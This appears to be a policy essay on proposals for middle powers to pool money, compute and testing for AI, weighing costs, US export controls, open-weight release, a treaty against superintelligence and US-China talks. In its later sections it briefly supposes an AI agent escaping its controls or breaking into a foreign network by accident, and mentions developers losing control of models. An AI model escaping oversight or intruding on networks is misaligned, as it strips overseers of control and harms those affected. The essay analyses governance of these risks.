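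The quality of the joint model would depend heavily on how many labs took part:

| Labs with $100 million each | Joint pretraining fund | Money freed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $90 million | $210 million |
| 4 | $120 million | $280 million |
| 10 | $300 million | $700 million |
| 37 | $1.11 billion | $2.59 billion |

Together, three labs would have a smaller pretraining budget than each had alone. Four labs, the number Tan and colleagues suggest for a start, would have only 20 percent more than each had alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, projects that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026. It would take 37 labs to reach that budget. Unless governments add new money, a small coalition would have to choose between large savings and a much stronger base model.

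### The cost of reaching the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, support a partnership much like the one Taylor and Tan want and believe it could produce frontier models. It would start far behind by their own figures, which put the United States at about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China at 15 percent and the EU at 5 percent. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion, though they warn that the underlying estimates are unreliable. They think pooled compute is likely to be enough for a frontier model in the next few years, but that keeping up would probably take far more investment.

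A program to stay at the frontier costs much more than one run and one cluster. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has tried to price the whole thing. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, arrives at roughly $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centers | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other political costs | 80 |
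| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Using rented and public compute until the data centers open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

Leicht presents these figures as guesses that should be right to within an order of magnitude. In an interview with Reed (2026), he added that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. He thinks the rich democracies could afford it together, but doubts that any treasury would fund a speculative venture with no clear market and no protection from American pressure.

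The EU is offering up to €10 billion in public money for as many as seven gigafactories and hopes to attract €20 billion from private investors, for a total of about $35 billion. Brookings compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026 alone, about 20 times as much. If each of the seven sites had 100,000 chips, together they would have less than a quarter of the number Leicht thinks the project needs.

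### Chips, pressure and slow decisions

More money would not end the dependence on American technology. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, has 44 investors and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so US export rules could still disrupt it. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

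The episode supports Taylor and Tan's warning about dependence but counts against their remedy. Leicht doubts that a government willing to restrict a model would let foreigners buy millions of American chips to build an equivalent. He suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold supplies that American chipmaking needs, such as Europe's lithography machines. Brookings warns that using these supplies as leverage would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It prefers stockpiles, varied suppliers and software that can move between systems.

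Washington might object to the coalition itself. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling countries that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. The letter was apparently aimed at a new Chinese-led organization, but its wording could also cover an Airbus for AI.

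Joint decisions are another weakness. Tan and colleagues expect member governments to favor their own companies, and cite Gaia-X, a European cloud project, as a warning. Brookings attributes the difference between Airbus and Gaia-X to responsibility. Airbus had its own balance sheet, a duty to deliver planes and customers with binding orders, while Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that any single party had to deliver. Proposed remedies include supermajority decisions and access to shared systems in return for contributions.

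These rules would not stop a member from leaving for a better offer. Leicht imagines the United States tempting one country with data centers and an exemption from export controls, and wants members to commit resources they cannot take back. Size is also a problem, because four labs can decide quickly but cannot raise anything like $500 billion, while a coalition large enough to raise it would have many more national interests to reconcile.

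### Build, adapt or import

Some critics think that middle powers should not try to build frontier models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends combining import deals with homegrown models somewhat behind the frontier. Chatham House describes a more dependent strategy, in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access.

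Abecassis and colleagues reply that foreign suppliers can cut off access and that even open models can carry restrictive licenses. They also expect security agencies to block the release of the most capable open models, which would leave anyone who relied on them further behind. Tan and colleagues partly agree with the critics. They say the world has enough good open models for now, and want the Public AI Company to start by building demand for them.

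Taylor and Tan claim that collaboration is the best course for middle powers whether AI plateaus, spreads slowly, reaches human-level generality or turns out to be a bubble. Leicht's case against half measures is a serious challenge to that claim. He argues that if the United States restricts access to the best models and they prove decisive, a model several months behind will not protect anyone, and that if it doesn't restrict access, importing is cheaper than building. He allows some exceptions, such as secure access for work that doesn't need the best model, or adapting a model with data that a country wants to keep private.

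Ticino's translation service is that kind of exception. A shared utility for adapting and serving open models would meet such needs at modest cost. Joint pretraining is harder to justify while good open models are free to download, but the case for it would be stronger if their American and Chinese developers stopped releasing them.

In Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and AI Adoption*, Tobias Burgers and Tran Thao Nguyen observe that Southeast Asia's efforts at AI independence mostly consist of localizing American and Chinese models with help from firms from both countries. Responding directly to Taylor and Tan, they think an "Airbus for ASEAN AI" deserves consideration but caution that it would require uncomfortable national choices.

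Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems rather than on a general-purpose model. Buyers in these areas care more about who controls the technology than about its price. Governments could supply much of the demand, since EU public authorities alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Even this plan would probably cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funding amounts to tens of billions.

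## What the proposals would and would not do about frontier AI risks

Taylor's two proposals are mainly about who controls AI and who benefits from it. Many people who worry about frontier AI fear that the most capable models might help someone make a pathogen or break into critical computer systems, or that their developers might lose control of them. Taylor has written little about these dangers, so the effect of his proposals on them must largely be inferred.

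### What Taylor says about risk

Armstrong and Taylor wrote in 2024 that slowing the use of frontier AI in one jurisdiction, "if it were even possible", would not mitigate risks from others. That is right for most countries. If Japan banned chatbots, its citizens would still receive scam emails written with American ones. The claim is much less true of the United States, whose firms control most of the world's AI compute. If the US government slowed the training of new models, and not just their use, the most dangerous capabilities would probably arrive later everywhere, at least until Chinese firms caught up.

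In their 2025 Taipei Times essay, Taylor and Tan claimed that collaboration is the middle powers' best course in any AI scenario, including artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). But the benefits they described were keeping pace with the United States and China and gaining autonomy and resilience. The harms they named were bullying by stronger states, dependence on vendors, worsening products, and social and environmental costs. Having its own AI would make a country safer if a foreign supplier cut it off, but no safer from a pathogen that someone designed with a foreign model.

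Taylor's emphasis is partly deliberate. In the interview *Why humans matter most in the age of AI* (Taylor and Ren, 2025), he divides the AI debate into a technology camp focused on capabilities and AGI and a policy camp focused on risk and rights. He thinks both neglect how people and AI could solve problems together. Taylor and colleagues want policy debates to shift from protecting humans from AI to protecting and fairly valuing what humans contribute to it. They mention safety once, when they call for benchmarks that cover collaboration and community outcomes as well as performance and safety.

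Taylor has most closely examined the risk to users' own minds. In *Context-maxxing*, Taylor and Krishna (2026) link reliance on vendors' chat services to eroding thinking skills. They recommend open-source software that keeps people's instructions and files under their own control and lets them switch between models. Krishna concedes in Brookings' *How to use generative AI without losing your mind* that this control means giving up some security. Users can hold a vendor accountable for a data breach, and experts generally consider open source more vulnerable.

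### Joint testing and outbreak monitoring

Taylor and Tan list evaluation among the things partner countries would own together. In an appendix to *Airbus for AI*, Tan and colleagues sketch how evaluation could work if a country ran its AI company as a public utility. Independent auditors would check the company's models for robustness, bias and potential for misuse, and a small charge on revenue would pay for the audits.

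Those audits would cover the coalition's own models. Pooled testers could also study American and Chinese models, for example by testing how much they help experts cause biological harm. According to a November 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, most studies of AI and biological risk look at whether a model helps novices, although experts with AI could be far more dangerous. Trials with experts need scarce biologists and suitable laboratories, which several countries could supply more easily than one.

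However, outside testers can examine only what a company makes available to them. Some developers give government institutes early access, but this is voluntary, and outsiders may never get to test a model that a company keeps for its own staff. After an alarming result, the coalition could warn its citizens or refuse to buy the model, but it could not stop the training. Another AI Frontiers essay proposes giving government the right to pause AI, but only the US or Chinese government could use that right effectively for the leading models.

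Biosecurity monitoring, one of Taylor and Tan's three pilots, avoids this problem because it doesn't require access to anyone's model. A system that looked for unusual pathogens in hospital samples and wastewater could detect an engineered outbreak whether its makers had used an American model, a Chinese one or none. That probably makes it the most useful of the three pilots against a catastrophe. But it would detect the pathogen only after it had begun to spread, and it would do nothing about cyberattacks or loss of control.

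### Bargaining power and a public alternative

Middle powers could also use their buying power by jointly refusing to buy any model that their testers had not examined before release. The summary of Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly concludes from past cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. Such a condition would affect the products a company sells to the coalition, but not how the company uses its models internally. A company could also forgo the sales if it found the condition too burdensome.

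The members might not want strict conditions anyway. An opinion article in Taiwan News notes that Taiwan's AI law of January 2026 imposes few hard obligations, and that South Korea's binding law gives companies at least a year before penalties apply. The article describes a collective action problem in which advanced democracies keep their rules light because each hopes to become the third major actor in AI. A joint laboratory could end that contest among its members, but the coalition would still have the same reason to impose only light conditions on the laboratory, because it would be trying to catch up with the United States and China.

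It would also have to compete for members. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) describes two rival groupings, the American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO. WAICO began in July 2026 with 29 founding members and promises accessible AI to emerging economies.

A public alternative to the leading firms' products would help most where buyers value reliability over raw ability. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for investing in trustworthy systems that outsiders can audit, rather than simply racing to match every frontier benchmark. This research could benefit everyone if the leading laboratories adopted it. But they would keep training models in the meantime, and a strong new competitor might make them hurry.

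### Open base models

Taylor and Tan want the joint laboratory to make its base models freely available. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan and colleagues praise open projects for their transparency. Outside researchers can inspect an open model for flaws, and no government can switch off the copies people already have. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June 2026, when the company suspended two models after a US export-control order.

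The same episode also shows that developers of open models give up the ability to withdraw them. Anthropic could withdraw its models because customers reached them through a service it controlled, but nobody could recall Apertus after four million downloads. Anyone with a copy of an open model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards and use it where no company can monitor it.

Leicht raised this problem in a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice. The interviewer asked why middle powers couldn't reassure Washington by building an open model that stayed slightly behind the frontier. Leicht replied that a four-month lag would leave American defenders four months to prepare for each new dangerous capability before "every terrorist, every non-state actor, every rogue nation" had it. American companies would have the same four months to sell their models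 before a free one undercut them.

Chinese developers already release strong open models, so releasing the coalition's model openly would add little danger as long as it was no more capable than the best open model already available. But the laboratory's purpose is to close the gap with the frontier, and open release would become more dangerous as it succeeded.

A compromise would be to release models in stages. The Public AI Inference Utility could host a new model while testers examined it, and the laboratory would publish the weights only if the testers found no serious new danger. People would get access early, and the laboratory could still withdraw the model until it published the weights. Tan and colleagues' audits would help, but one passage in their appendix suggests linking a utility's permitted investment to "open-weights releases or independent audits". Those cannot be alternatives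 for a dangerous model, which would need to be audited before its weights were released.

### A treaty against superintelligence

A much more drastic proposal would have middle powers prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Its drafters argue that the first country to automate AI research would gain a lead that nobody could overcome. Middle powers would then depend on that country's goodwill and on its ability to control the AI it had built. The drafters therefore propose a binding agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower.

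Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and imports of AI services from non-members. If a country crossed agreed limits on AI research, they would tighten export controls, then impose sanctions and embargoes, and finally isolate it economically. In extreme cases they could claim a right to preemptive self-defense. They would escalate together, so that no member faced retaliation alone.

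The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Rich countries would find the population threshold harder to meet. On rough 2024 figures, the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 30 percent of world GDP but only 9 percent of the population. The EU and India together would meet both thresholds. A treaty coalition would therefore need at least one very populous developing country, whereas Tan and colleagues name only rich countries as candidates for their Airbus for AI.

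Verification would be difficult. The drafters leave it to a separate framework that countries would join. Because the United States and China control about 90 percent of AI compute, inspectors could see little unless those two governments let them in. Enforcement may be even harder. The drafters concede that a superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach might accept even complete isolation. They defend the threat of force by citing the possibility of human extinction, but using force against a nuclear-armed state could itself cause a catastrophe.

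Taylor's proposals do not include the inspectors or penalties that a treaty limiting frontier AI would need. His shared infrastructure could still make such a treaty easier to join, because countries that gave up American and Chinese AI services would need a substitute. But the treaty would conflict with his plan for a joint laboratory if the laboratory reached the frontier, because the treaty's limits would then apply to it.

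### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Direct talks have the advantage of including the two governments whose companies build the most capable models. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a further agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

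An incident channel needs little verification. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, American officials could call to explain before Beijing treated the intrusion as an attack, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe them. Guardrails on what companies may train would require much more, including a definition of what is forbidden, access to data centers or chip records, and a penalty for cheating. The public accounts of the November talks include none of these.

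Preventing misuse by non-state actors may be the easiest place to start. ThinkTankWeekly's *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026) summarizes Brookings essays that call for shared safety guidelines and crisis channels between the two countries, to keep terrorists and criminals from using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither government wants to help such groups, so neither has much reason to cheat. Middle powers are not party to the bilateral talks, but if they had built a respected joint testing program, they could share its methods or offer its staff as neutral inspectors.

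### From small teams to rival states

In his interview with Ren, Taylor describes the "hidden profile" task, a psychology experiment in which each member of a team holds a different piece of information and the team can solve a puzzle only if everyone shares. He thinks the same logic holds "across scales", including in international cooperation. In *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (Brookings, 2025), he and Scott Page list what helps a group commit to action: common knowledge, neutral ground, practical tasks and enough personal connection that people follow through.

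Taylor does not propose applying this to frontier AI, so what follows is an inference. Officials and scientists would start with narrow tasks, such as comparing test methods or agreeing on a format for accident reports. The same people would keep working together, and each task would serve a national interest as well as the common one.

Participants in the hidden profile task all want to solve the puzzle, whereas rival states may do better by withholding what they know. A full account of how an AI agent escaped its controls might also reveal what the agent can do, and a country that promised restraint might gain a great deal by racing in secret.

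Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two powers each gain 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. A power that secretly races while the other holds back gains T points a year for k years, until the other notices and both race from then on. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year, from 0 to 1. Holding back is at least as good as cheating if

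δᵏ ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 1)

| Yearly gain from cheating (T) | Years before the rival notices (k) | Lowest δ at which holding back pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.97 |

The numbers are invented, but in general slow detection and a large prize both make restraint harder to sustain. If one side could win a permanent lead by racing in secret, as the treaty's drafters fear, the other side could never retaliate, and the first would have no reason to hold back, however patient it was.

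Repeated joint work might help a little, by giving each side something to lose and more chances to notice odd behavior. It cannot replace inspection, and the two may be hard to combine, because arms inspectors are there to monitor, while Taylor and Page want people to feel confident that shared AI tools will represent their interests and not "monitor or control them".

Taylor and Tan's test for joint projects, that self-interest should outweigh the burden of cooperating, supports the same conclusion. Accident reporting and outbreak monitoring could pass this test because countries that take part get useful warnings. A limit on the most capable models probably could not, because a country is most tempted to break it when all the others comply.
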